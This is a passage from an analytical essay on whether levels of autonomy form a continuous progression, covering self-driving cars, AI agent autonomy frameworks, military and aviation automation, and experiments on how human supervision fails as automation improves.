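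He admitted that one could argue over whether this step is incremental. A company can add sensors from one model to the next, as Mobileye plans to, and better software can reduce both kinds of error with the sensors a car already has. The case for separate designs is strongest against a company that has sold a million cars with fixed hardware and promised that software will provide the remaining capability. The case then depends on whether the cameras in those cars capture enough information, which is a question about particular equipment rather than levels of autonomy.

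Urmson also compared how often each kind of system has to make a correct decision. American drivers make a mistake that leads to a crash about once every 100,000 miles, so an emergency braking system has to act correctly about that often. A self-driving car makes about ten decisions a second, or roughly 1,000 per mile, which comes to about 100 million for every one the braking system makes.

The comparison is out of date. SAE International excludes emergency braking from its scale because it acts only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's role. A modern Level 2 system steers and controls speed continuously, so it makes decisions many times a second, as a robotaxi does. It can also slow down when a pedestrian looks uncertain. It still differs from a robotaxi in that a driver may catch its bad decisions, but how much this matters depends on how many of them would otherwise cause a crash.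 Most wouldn't, because the system can usually correct a bad decision a tenth of a second later.

Waymo has kept to Urmson's position since he left. In an interview reported by Bloomberg (2021), John Krafcik, then its chief executive, called it a "misconception" that a company could keep developing driver assistance until it jumped to full autonomy. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* returned to the subject in August 2026, and the company now calls that route a "false summit", a point that looks like the top of a mountain until one gets there, according to Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*.

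Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, gave more specific reasons behind the slogan in the news site Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). He said Waymo had tried pure "end-to-end" systems, in which one neural network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands, but they did not meet its safety standard at the scale on which it operates. He also said the cars could see far better with cameras, radar and lidar together than with any of them missing.

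Few companies have comparable experience, so this testimony deserves some weight. But Waymo competes with Tesla, and Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo recommends would favour its own head start. Its evidence is also mostly about which sensors and software work, so a company could accept all of it and still begin with a supervised product that had lidar. Waymo's success shows that its own route can work, but it doesn't rule out Tesla's.

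### Choosing the user's role

A different argument for deliberate choice comes from research on AI agents, programs that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks for a user. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. By autonomy they mean how far developers have designed the agent to work without the user's involvement, and by capability they mean how well it performs on tests.

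They illustrate this with an imaginary agent whose AI model, tools and computer stay the same at all five of their levels. The user asks it to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022, and the table shows how it could handle that request at each level.

| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports when asked |
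| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice; the user can comment but not take over directly |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs permission, for example to log in to a website |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can watch it or switch it off |

An agent with few abilities can also be highly autonomous. For example, an agent that can use only a calculator might run all day unsupervised. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which each agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's model, tools or setting.

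Other researchers tie autonomy more closely to capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts the position of Feng and colleagues with an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues, in which AI reaches higher levels of autonomy as it becomes more capable. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes a compromise that gives each agent one level for what it can do and another for what its operators allow. In this scheme, capability is continuous, and it informs the permission level but does not determine it.

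Feng and colleagues concede that capability influences autonomy, and their proposed method of measuring autonomy depends heavily on it. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adds help until the agent succeeds often enough. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. A more capable agent will need less help and so get a higher level, whatever level its developers intended.

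Designers are therefore freer to add a human supervisor than to remove one. A robotaxi company can put a supervisor in a car that doesn't need one, but a carmaker can't safely remove the supervisor from a car that does. Vehicles also allow people fewer roles than office software does, because a car at motorway speed can't wait for anyone's approval. A software agent that can't open an article can wait an hour for its user to log in.

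The example also supports the case for separate designs less than it seems to. Feng and colleagues get all five levels from one agent by changing when it has to involve the user. They show that somebody has to choose the human's role, but the underlying agent is the same at every level.

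## The case against any single scale

A third group thinks that most systems have no single level of autonomy. The two sides so far disagree about how a system gets from one level to the next, but both assume that it sits at one level at a time. An aircraft or a ship performs many tasks at once, and its designers divide each task differently between people and machines. On this view, a single level for the whole system makes no more sense than a single temperature for a kitchen with a hot oven and a freezer.

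### Many tasks, many levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy, partly because a system can be at several levels at once. For example, a small reconnaissance drone may fly itself between points on a map while a soldier spends hours searching its raw video for targets. Its navigation is near the top of any scale and its search for targets is near the bottom, so an average would describe neither.

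The task force also thought the armed services had misread Sheridan's scale. He had meant it as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a computer were working together at a given moment, but the services turned it into a development plan, with the levels as milestones. Planners then concentrated on what the machine could do and neglected the people who had to work with it. The Predator drone collected so much data that the military needed 30 percent more analysts to sort through it, and only 5 percent of the data reached soldiers on foot. Planners had expected to run 20 drone patrols, but commanders came to demand 85, around the clock. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single unmanned combat air patrol.

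The Defense Science Board's position gives some support to each of the other two camps. The Board calls autonomy a continuum, from human control of every decision to light oversight of a computer that handles many functions. Wiener would have agreed. But the task force denied that the levels are increasingly difficult steps for developers to work through, and Urmson would agree. The two claims are compatible because the continuum describes how much people delegate at a given moment, not the order in which engineers should build systems.

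The task force also insisted that no machine is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. This seems to rule out unsupervised operation mostly because the task force used the word "supervision" broadly, to include a commander's general oversight of a mission. A robotaxi company has similar oversight when it decides where its cars may go, but nobody there has to be ready to take over the driving.

The task force proposed that designers examine a system from three angles instead of using levels. Designers would look at who benefits from the automation, from the operator of one vehicle up to the commander of the whole mission, and at how the division of work changes between the start, middle and end of a mission. Most effort had gone into the middle, but the task force thought that automating the Predator's takeoff and landing could save 30 percent of its operating costs. Finally, designers would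 check five trade-offs that automation tends to upset.

| What designers have to balance | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The best results in expected conditions, and the ability to adapt | The system breaks down when something surprising happens |
| Following a plan efficiently, and checking that it still fits | The system sticks to a plan that events have overtaken |
| Deciding centrally, and spreading decisions among units | Coordination takes too many people |
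| Local detail, and the wider picture | Operators drown in data and decide slowly |
| Short-term and long-term goals | Cooperation between people and machines breaks down |

This framework would probably have exposed the Predator's staffing problem earlier than a scale from 1 to 10 would have. It is less useful for deciding when a human can safely leave, because the military always has a commander somewhere, so the task force never had to answer that question.

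### Two axes in one list

SAE International's driving standard supports part of the case against a single scale. It treats the human's role and the operating conditions as independent of each other but, "for simplicity", combines the two into one list of levels. An accurate description of a feature therefore has to give both its level and its operational design domain. Two cruise control systems may both be at Level 1 even though one works only in slow traffic and the other only at high speed.

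When autonomy is measured on two axes, one system is clearly more autonomous than another only if it takes on at least as much of the human's role and works in all the same conditions. The airport shuttle and the open-road Level 3 car are each ahead on one axis, so neither is more autonomous overall.

Two axes also make the dispute between Tesla and Waymo easier to understand. Both companies want a car that drives almost anywhere without a human. Tesla began with a wide domain and a human supervisor, whom it plans to remove. Waymo removed the human within a limited area and has been widening that area. Both can accurately describe their progress as gradual, but Waymo had to operate without a human fallback from the start, in conditions it could choose. Tesla would have to do so in a large and difficult domain.

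The second axis is not a simple quantity either, because there is no common unit for comparing a motorway in the rain with a dry city street. SAE International notes that a manufacturer may also restrict a system's domain for business reasons, such as expected revenue. A system that could drive anywhere in North America but stays in the United States for legal reasons can still count as Level 5.

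In *Enough Fluff*, Kaliardos (2022), of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), found many more dimensions within the driving levels. He started with three driving functions (steering, controlling speed, and responding to objects and events). Each has a normal mode and a fallback mode, which makes six. In each of these, someone or something must also judge whether the conditions are suitable, which makes 12. Separating decisions from actions makes 24. If a designer could give each of the 24 to either a human or a machine, there would be 2²⁴ possible arrangements, or almost 17 million, compared with SAE International's six levels.

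Most of those arrangements would be absurd, such as a car in which the computer decided how hard to brake and the driver had to press the pedal. Six well-chosen categories could cover the cars people actually make, and Kaliardos accepts that the levels may be good enough for describing cars. But he objects to using such categories to approve designs. An aircraft may have hundreds of functions, and specialists at the FAA analyse them in detail without using automation categories. He argues that a whole aircraft belongs in a category only if every function on it does.

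### The 2018 debate

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published an issue in which researchers argued about whether to keep levels. David Kaber, an engineer who had helped develop an earlier set of levels, opened the issue. He admitted that experiments on levels had produced inconsistent results, but he wanted to improve them by describing in more detail how people respond to each level.

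Christopher Miller replied that any set of levels divides a continuous, multidimensional space into blocks and treats everything inside a block as the same. His counterexample was an e-mail filter that might delete obvious fraud without telling anyone, move doubtful messages to a junk folder that the user can check, and leave everything else alone. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, it would be near the top for obvious fraud and at the bottom for the messages it leaves alone. The user can also change the filter's behaviour by marking a message as junk, which a single number can't represent.

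Miller wasn't against categories in general. A map is more useful because it leaves out most of what is on the ground, but the mapmaker has to know which details matter. He thought researchers did not yet know this about people and automation, so they needed better models before they could define good levels. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, summarised Miller as accepting that levels can highlight some causes of human performance while missing details that designers need.

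In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that levels of automation predict how well skilled people will work with complex systems, partly because of their own experiments in nuclear control rooms. They also pointed to practitioners who had tried levels and given them up. Several airlines had written rigid levels into their policies for pilots, but found that pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, and that the resulting combinations have no natural order. The airlines then let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, nobody said yes when a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful.

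The fact that one group of drilling engineers said nothing is weak evidence. The airlines provide stronger evidence, because they had a practical reason to want levels to work and dropped them after using them. Their experience shows that levels are a poor way to tell a trained pilot how to use a dozen separate features. A car buyer has a simpler problem, since she mostly needs to know whether she may look away from the road.

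According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber replied to critics of this sort that levels are useful and that nobody should discard them before a replacement is ready. They answered that a model that predicts poorly isn't very useful, and that a critic can be right about a bad theory without having a better one. Their answer seems correct for levels as a theory of human performance, but levels used only as convenient labels don't have to predict anything. Kaber later treated levels as one method among several. Designers would use them early on to list feasible ways of dividing the work, and could use a more descriptive version alongside other methods in the detailed design.

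Other defenders also kept levels but made weaker claims for them. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that simplifying parts of his model and elaborating others could address some of Kaber's concerns. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, presented a model of human oversight in which the level of autonomy is one of several design choices. None of these defences requires a machine to have a single level that rises as it improves.

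Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, took the criticism to the US road safety regulator, which had adopted the SAE levels. They complained that the levels specify who does what but neglect how the driver and the car should work together. They asked readers to imagine sharing an assignment with someone who has the only instructions. That person may stop without notice, and you must then finish the job at once and take all the blame if it fails. They thought Level 2 put drivers in this position because it automates whatever the technology can manage and leaves the rest to the human. They also noted that Sheridan himself had written in 2018 that levels were never "a prescription for designing automation".

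Canellas and Haga's example is a good criticism of Level 2 cars but a weaker one of the scale. SAE International's standard defines a role for the human at every level and imposes no requirements. A carmaker could build a Level 2 system that communicated well with its driver. But if people are bad at supervising, as Canellas and Haga also argue, better communication may not be enough, and their case starts to resemble Young and Stanton's case for separate designs.

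### High control and high automation

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, put automation and human control on separate axes. He objected to the assumption, shared by Sheridan and Verplank's scale and the SAE levels, that more automation must mean less human control. An airbag has high automation and low human control, because nobody could react in time to fire it. A piano has low automation and high human control, and a mousetrap is low on both. A surgical robot can be high on both, since it lets a surgeon make more precise cuts than she could by hand.

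He wanted designers to aim for high control and high automation in complex tasks that people don't yet understand well, but he thought either could go too far. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that pushed the aircraft's nose down, and pilots had no training in how to override it, which he considered excessive automation. A car that a drunk person can start gives its driver too much control.

The scheme works well for tools like the surgical robot, where a person is already doing the work and wants to do it better. It is harder to apply to a robotaxi, because "control" can mean control over the trip or over the steering. A passenger can control the trip by choosing the destination and asking the car to stop, however much of the driving is automated. But she doesn't control the steering, and the car can't depend on her to correct it because it must stay safe if she falls asleep.

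Someone can reject the single scale and still believe in a continuous progression, as Shneiderman did. He proposed two axes, but he expected modest features such as collision avoidance to improve until drivers needed to control their cars less, while regional centres supervised traffic much as air traffic controllers do.

### Whether a boundary survives

The critics have shown that autonomy has many dimensions, but a space with many dimensions can still have a sharp boundary. Position on a map varies continuously along two coordinates, yet people on either side of a coastline need different vehicles. The critics would need a further argument to show that autonomy has no such boundary.

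The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) adopts much of the critics' view. It holds that designers automate particular tasks rather than aircraft, and it discourages broad terms such as "autonomous aircraft". However, it still uses yes-or-no questions to sort each task into one of four categories.

| FAA category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot supervise it? | Can the pilot do the task? |
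|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

No category quite matches the boundary that matters for unsupervised operation. An "alternative" system needs no supervision while it is running, but the pilot takes over in conditions it can't handle. The system might give her an hour's notice or only ten seconds, in which case she has to be ready throughout the flight. In the "autonomous" category nobody can step in, so the FAA requires the automation to behave appropriately in all possible operating conditions.

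The categories for separate tasks can be combined into an answer for the whole vehicle. Give each safety-critical task a score *h*, which is 1 if a human must watch it or be ready to take it over and 0 if not. The vehicle's score is the highest of these:

H = max(h₁, h₂, …, hₙ)

If a vehicle has 30 such tasks and engineers have dealt with 29 of them, H is still 1 and somebody still has to be there. When they deal with the last one, H drops to 0 and nobody has to be there. Even if each task has its own scale and engineers improve the vehicle one task at a time, there is still a sharp boundary between needing a human and not needing one. The formula doesn't show whether the thirtieth task is like the other 29 or requires engineers to redesign the vehicle.

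In practice, nobody can list every task. The FAA points out that pilots deal with failures and situations that the designers never anticipated. A company that has automated every task on its list may still rely on a human for something that isn't on it, and might find this out only after the human has gone.

People can also share the job of standing by to help, which makes the boundary look less sharp. The FAA describes planned operations in which a small group of people manages a larger group of aircraft. Suppose each aircraft needs its operator's help 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. An operator with 10 aircraft would face two or more calls at once about 0.4 percent of the time, or about 37 hours in a year of continuous flying. An operator with 100 aircraft would face overlapping calls about a quarter of the time. As the aircraft improve, the number of operators per aircraft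 can fall smoothly from one to a tenth and then to a hundredth, but someone has to be on shift as long as any aircraft might suddenly need help to stay safe.

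## What each view predicts

When one operator supervises 100 aircraft that each used to need their own, people who believe in a continuous progression see steady progress, while people who believe in separate designs see a system that still needs an operator. Both are right about the facts, so settling the dispute requires questions that the three positions would answer differently.

Gradual progress is consistent with both views, since Tesla and Waymo can both say that theirs is gradual. The International Transport Forum's *Automated and Autonomous Driving* (2015) calls both routes incremental. It labels adding automation to ordinary cars "something everywhere", and starting with driverless vehicles in a small area "everything somewhere".

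### Six tests

The supervision test measures how total risk, the rate of dangerous errors that the supervisor fails to catch, changes as the machine makes fewer errors. If autonomy is a continuous progression, total risk should keep falling. If the levels are separate designs, it should rise for a while, because supervisors relax faster than the machine improves. The International Transport Forum warned that the safety gains from automation might not be "immediate or linear", but risk can fall unevenly without rising, so only a rise would count against a continuous progression.

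People who reject a single scale expect no standard risk curve. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) separates a machine's self-sufficiency (how well it can look after itself) from its self-directedness (how free it is from outside control). NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than the agency allowed. A large team of engineers managed them closely because a mistake would have been very expensive. The opposite error is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. On this view, the risk depends on the gap between ability and freedom and on whether people can tell what the machine is doing, so two systems at the same level could have quite different risk curves.

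The requirements test is whether neighbouring levels differ in their settings or in having new functions. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) illustrates a difference in settings. It defines each level by the set of actions the automation may take, so engineers can change the level by changing the set. People who think the levels are separate designs expect that at some point permitting more actions won't be enough, and engineers will have to add a function the lower level didn't have.

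Anyone who predicts a leap between levels needs to say in advance where it will occur. The International Transport Forum expected a "significant technical and conceptual leap" between Levels 2 and 3, when the driver stops monitoring the road. SAE International calls automated fallback the main difference between Levels 3 and 4. Accepting a leap at either place after seeing the results would make the prediction much easier to satisfy. Some cases are also borderline. If the driver of a Level 3 car ignores its alarm, the car may stop in its lane and turn on its hazard lights. SAE International calls this a "failure mitigation strategy" and doesn't count it as fallback, but an engineer could reasonably see it as a crude version of the same function.

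The evidence test is whether a safety record built up under supervision predicts the record without it. *ARC* (2026), a proposed scheme for governing robots, relies partly on the assumption that it does. Robots would earn higher levels of autonomy through more supervised hours, fewer interventions and a more dependable fallback. If autonomy is a continuous progression, the intervention rate should be a good forecast of what happens when the human leaves. If the levels are separate designs, the forecast should fail, because the human was part of what made the record good. *ARC* also ties permission to the setting, so a robot allowed to work alone in a warehouse may not be allowed to in a care home. That is closer to the third position, under which a record should carry over for some tasks and places but not others.

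The views differ on whether people and companies can divide responsibility by degrees. The International Transport Forum thought that liability "could gradually shift" from drivers to manufacturers. Rødseth and Wennersberg hold that either the operator or the automation is in control at any given time, which implies a switch. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, notes in *UNECE talks could accelerate "Level 2++" driving in Europe* that the driver of a car with assisted driving remains responsible for everything the car does. Critics of a single scale expect different parties to answer for different tasks. A test of these predictions has to specify whether it concerns duty or damages, because a court could split the damages 70 to 30 between two parties who each had a full duty to prevent the crash.

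The descent test is whether unsupervised systems grew out of fielded supervised ones, meaning systems that customers or operators used for real work. John Krafcik's remark to a German magazine, which Bloomberg reported, amounts to a prediction that robotaxis won't descend from driver assistance. Some cases, such as Uber's London service, are hard to classify. It launched on September 3 with 15 self-driving vehicles and a safety driver in each, according to Bangor University's *Human safety drivers in Uber robotaxis could lose skills*. SAE International's rule would make the taxis Level 4 vehicles if the companies plan to remove those drivers, even though the taxis already work under supervision. A sensible rule is to count a system as a fielded supervised product only if its maker would be content to keep selling it with the supervisor. Otherwise, almost every robotaxi would count in favor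 of the continuous path, because companies test them with drivers first.

The last test is whether there are gaps at the middle levels. If the path is continuous, products should exist at those levels and people should keep using them. If the designs are separate, companies should skip the middle levels or try them and give up. David Mindell, a historian of engineering at MIT, told MIT News in 2015 that technology might reasonably reduce drivers' workload in increments, but he doesn't think total automation is the logical endpoint. If he is right, many products will stay at the middle levels. Stable products there would therefore fit both his view and the continuous path, and to distinguish them, one would have to see whether those products later moved to higher levels.

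| Test | Continuous path | Separate designs | No single scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Risk falls as the machine improves. *Against:* it rises over some range | Risk rises before it falls. *Against:* it falls throughout, with ordinary users | The curve depends on the task and on feedback to the human. *Against:* the same curve nearly everywhere |
| Requirements | More of the same functions, or new settings. *Against:* a level needs a function that the one below lacks | A whole new function at a boundary named in advance. *Against:* makers cross it by changing settings | Requirements vary by task and conditions. *Against:* the level alone predicts them |
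| Evidence | The supervised record forecasts the unsupervised one. *Against:* forecasts fail badly | The forecast fails. *Against:* forecasts made in advance prove accurate | It works for some tasks and places. *Against:* it works, or fails, everywhere |
| Responsibility | It shifts in small steps. *Against:* one party keeps all of it until a switch | It switches. *Against:* two parties each hold part of one duty | It differs by task. *Against:* one party answers for every task |
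| Descent | Fielded supervised products became unsupervised. *Against:* unsupervised systems have other origins | Unsupervised systems began as separate projects. *Against:* a supervised product became one through upgrades | Each function has its own history. *Against:* whole products share one line of descent |
| Gaps | The middle levels are in use and lead upwards. *Against:* they stay empty | Makers skip or abandon them. *Against:* they last, and people use them safely | Products mix levels and may stay mixed. *Against:* products fit one level each and climb in order |

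The predictions in the third column are the easiest to satisfy, because "it depends" fits almost any untidy result. The third position is worth testing only if it would be considered wrong when a system's level alone predicts its risk, equipment and legal treatment about as well as a detailed description would.

Which tests matter also depends on the decision. A company deciding whether it can upgrade its supervised product into an unsupervised one mostly needs the results on requirements and evidence. It can use the supervision test to judge whether selling the intermediate versions would be safe. The descent and gaps tests are weaker guides because they show what companies have done, and a route that nobody has completed may still be possible.

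### Experiments and history

Researchers can run the supervision test in a simulator by giving all volunteers the same duty to watch and varying how often the machine fails. They could also change only the user's role, as Feng and colleagues did with their imaginary agent. They would give every volunteer the same driving software, then ask some to watch the road and others only to answer an alarm.

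This takes many hours of testing when errors are rare. If a system makes one dangerous error every 10,000 kilometres and travels at 100 kilometres an hour, a volunteer would have to sit in the simulator for 100 hours, on average, to encounter one. Observing 50 errors would take 5,000 hours, or 2,500 volunteers for two hours each. Researchers can make the simulated machine fail more often, but that probably keeps the volunteers more alert than a customer who has had no trouble for a year.

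Engineers can also test the requirements partly by experiment. On a closed track, they could disconnect a sensor or a computer from a supervised car, forbid the person inside to help, and see whether the car reaches a safe stop. They would then list what they had to add before it did. For the evidence test, a company would publish a forecast based on its supervised record, remove the humans, and compare the forecast with the results. It can't do this freely on public roads, because a wrong forecast could endanger strangers, and a closed track is a different operational design domain.

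Claims about responsibility are tested mainly by reading laws, contracts and judgments. Mock juries could show how people divide blame but not what the law requires. Claims about descent and gaps rest on history, which offers few cases, and none of them can be rerun with a different regulator or a richer company.

### Misleading inferences

Neither the numbering of SAE International's levels nor the sharp boundaries between them shows how development happens. According to an essay in Technology and Society, a scheme that points in one direction, without any assessment of whether the destination is desirable, "makes for a poor roadmap".

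A rise in risk doesn't show a break between levels of autonomy either. If the risk goes from 10 to 14 and then down to 6 as the machine improves, it still passes through every value in between. The higher risk is a good reason not to sell the versions near the peak, but it doesn't show that engineers need a different design to get past them.

Regulators and markets can determine the order in which products appear. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that in January 2026 UN delegates endorsed standards that let supervised cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June. If a carmaker sold the supervised features first, the order might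 reflect only the dates of the rules, not the technology. The International Transport Forum warned in 2015 that regulation could lock in one pathway over a potentially better one. Markets can also change the order, for example when a middle-level product disappears because customers won't pay for it.

Shared software is poor evidence of a shared safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose a supervised car and a driverless car run identical code for recognising pedestrians. The supervised car's safety case can include the claim that an attentive driver will brake if the code misses someone. The driverless car's makers can't use that claim, so they need another argument to replace it.

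Failed projects are also easy to overlook. Imagine that 30 companies try to upgrade supervised products and three succeed, while ten design unsupervised systems from scratch and three succeed. Upgrading succeeds 10 percent of the time and designing from scratch 30 percent, but someone who looks only at the six working systems will think that both routes do equally well. A list of products on sale today has the same weakness, because it doesn't show whether companies skipped a missing level or tried it and abandoned it.

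### One product family, six results

Suppose a company makes three models of truck that move containers around ports. The Watch has a driver who must supervise it. The Standby has a driver who may look away but must respond to an alarm within ten seconds. The Solo has nobody aboard.

The first version of the Watch's software makes 200 dangerous errors per million kilometres and drivers miss 2 percent of them, so four get through. The second version makes 50, but drivers have begun to trust it and miss 12 percent, so six get through. The third makes five and drivers miss 40 percent, so two get through. Risk rises before it falls, as people who see the levels as separate designs predict, though the third version is still safer than the first.

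The Watch needs three additions to become the Standby: an alarm, a camera that checks whether the driver is awake, and software that can keep the truck going for ten seconds. The engineers think of these as additions to an existing system. The Solo needs a backup computer, a second steering motor and a separate braking circuit, because the truck has to stop safely by itself after a fault. The requirements therefore look fairly continuous up to the Standby and change sharply after it.

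The company uses the supervised record to forecast that the Solo will make five dangerous errors per million kilometres. The forecast is correct among the container stacks, but the rate at the port gate is 30, because drivers there had been using hand signals to settle who went first, and nobody had logged these as interventions. Critics of a single scale would expect this mixed result.

The port's contracts make the driver responsible in the Watch and the manufacturer in the Solo. In the Standby, the duty switches to the driver ten seconds after an alarm. After one crash, the duty had switched, but the insurers divided the cost 60 to 40 because the alarm was too quiet. The result therefore depends on whether the test is about the duty or the cost.

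The Solo's development from the Watch favours a continuous progression. Ports used the Watch for eight years before the same team turned it into the Solo, keeping most of its software. The Standby's short life is weaker evidence for separate designs than it seems. The company withdrew it after two years because ports still had to pay a driver and saw no saving, which would have been true even if the Standby had been perfectly safe.

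A rival that considered only how the Solo developed from earlier systems might budget for eight years of software updates and discover near the end that it also needed new brakes. If it considered only the brakes, it might start from scratch and lose eight years of revenue and data that the Watch could have provided.

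## How human supervision fails as automation improves

Whether a supervised car becomes more dangerous as its software improves depends on two numbers. Let *e* be the number of dangerous errors the machine makes per mile, and *m* the fraction of them that the human misses. If every missed error causes an accident, the accident rate is

R = e × m

Better engineering lowers *e*, but R still rises if *m* grows faster than 1/*e*. The table gives invented figures for three cars.

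| Car | Errors per mile (*e*) | Fraction missed (*m*) | Accidents per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early supervised car | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 1 |
| Improved supervised car | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Unsupervised car | 0.0000001 | 1 (nobody is watching) | 0.1 |

The early car makes a dangerous error every ten miles, so its driver stays alert and misses one error in 100,000. The improved car goes 1,000 miles between errors. Its driver has relaxed and misses one in 100, so the car has ten times as many accidents per mile. The unsupervised car is the safest of the three because it makes one error in ten million miles.

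The formula also shows how much a machine has to improve before it can operate without a supervisor. With nobody to catch errors, the new error rate must be no higher than the old *e* × *m*, so the machine has to become 1/*m* times better. This factor is larger when the supervisor misses fewer errors. The early car would need a 100,000-fold improvement to match its own supervised record, while the improved car would need only a 100-fold improvement.

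The accident rate R can't rise forever, because *m*, the driver's chance of missing an error, can't exceed 1. Suppose *m* is proportional to 1/*e*ᵖ, where *e* is the machine's error rate. As the machine improves, R falls if *p* is below 1 and rises if *p* is above 1. Between the two supervised cars *p* is 1.5, so each tenfold cut in errors makes the driver about 32 times as likely to miss one. If this trend continued, she would miss every error once the car made one about every 21,500 miles, and accidents would peak at about 46 per million miles. Engineers would then have to cut the error rate by another factor of 46 to match the early car's record. Young and Stanton's cliff-edge principle amounts to advice not to sell the versions between the early car and the one that matches its record.

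*m* can also rise for a harmless reason. Suppose 99 percent of a car's errors are easy to notice, and the driver misses one in 1,000 of them. The other 1 percent are hard to notice, and she misses half of those, so *m* is about 0.6 percent. If engineers fix all the easy errors, *m* rises to 50 percent, even though she is as attentive as before and accidents have fallen by about a sixth. A rise in *m* is a bad sign only if people start missing the same kind of error more often.

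In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to expect human supervision to fail as automation improves. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then rely on the same people to notice when the machine goes wrong. Operators who rarely do the task get out of practice, yet they tend to have to take over in the unusual situations that need the most skill. Bainbridge also noted that even a motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most operator training.

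### More automation in the laboratory

Automation can improve by making fewer errors or by doing more of the task. Most of the laboratory evidence is about automation that does more of the task, which researchers call a higher degree of automation (DOA). In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea that a higher degree of automation helps people while it works and hurts them more when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

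The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and others. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the system from least to most automated and checked whether people's results followed the same order. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is +1 if more automation always went with better results, −1 if it always went with worse ones, and 0 if there was no pattern. While the automation worked, the average tau for performance was +0.51. When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, the average was −0.34. People also tended to know less about the current state of the system as automation increased (average −0.29), although several experiments found no such loss.

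The trade-off was strongest where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In a hospital, this would be like going from a computer that suggests a diagnosis to one that also recommends a treatment. Among the six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses an action, the average after a failure was −0.90. This may be because people who still choose the action themselves have to keep track of what is going on.

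This is the best laboratory evidence for a threshold, but it is limited. Only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a failure. The method also used only the order of the results, so it can't distinguish a sudden drop in performance from a gradual decline. An experiment would score −1 whether people got slightly worse at every step or had small losses followed by a large one at the last step.

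Jamieson and Skraaning objected that most participants in the meta-analysis were students doing simple tasks after a few hours of training. They found that only four of its experiments used anyone else, and that these gave the lumberjack effect little support. But only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured how people performed after the automation failed, and it found no effect of the degree of automation. The other three couldn't have shown that more automation worsens performance after a failure, so they are weak evidence against the lumberjack effect.

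In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported an experiment in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, with different degrees of automation. Crews were more aware of the situation when automation was higher, the opposite of the predicted effect. The expected changes in workload and in performance after a failure did not appear.

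In reply, Wickens and colleagues pointed out that the automation, a computer system that helped crews test the plant's pressure relief equipment, never failed. The failure was a valve that wouldn't close. They also objected that each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference, and that nobody had measured routine performance. The test of awareness asked operators which readings were important, not what the readings were. In their own ratings, the operators did report more trouble staying involved as automation increased, which fits the lumberjack effect.

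The objection about the valve matters most for the risk formula, since *m* is the fraction of the machine's own errors that people miss. The nuclear experiment tested crews with a broken valve and a working assistant, so it did not directly measure *m*. Skraaning and Jamieson later answered that automation often goes wrong because something it depends on has failed. In the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the software acted on false readings from a sensor. That is a good reason to study a wider range of failures, but the assistant in the nuclear experiment kept working despite the broken valve.

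Wickens and colleagues consider it an open question whether the laboratory results hold for professionals in complex work. That question matters less for cars than for power plants, because most people who buy a car with automation they must supervise have years of practice at driving but none at supervising. In that respect, they are more like the students in laboratory studies than licensed plant operators.

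### Drivers who looked and still crashed

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested how well 106 Volvo employees supervised an automated car on a track near Gothenburg. None of them worked on automated driving. Each sat at the wheel for half an hour while the car followed another one almost perfectly. The car in front then swerved, revealing a stationary dummy car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead.

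The 30 people in the first experiment had only general instructions to supervise. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at some point, and one was asleep when the dummy car appeared. Only six steered to avoid it. In this experiment the car braked by itself, so nobody crashed.

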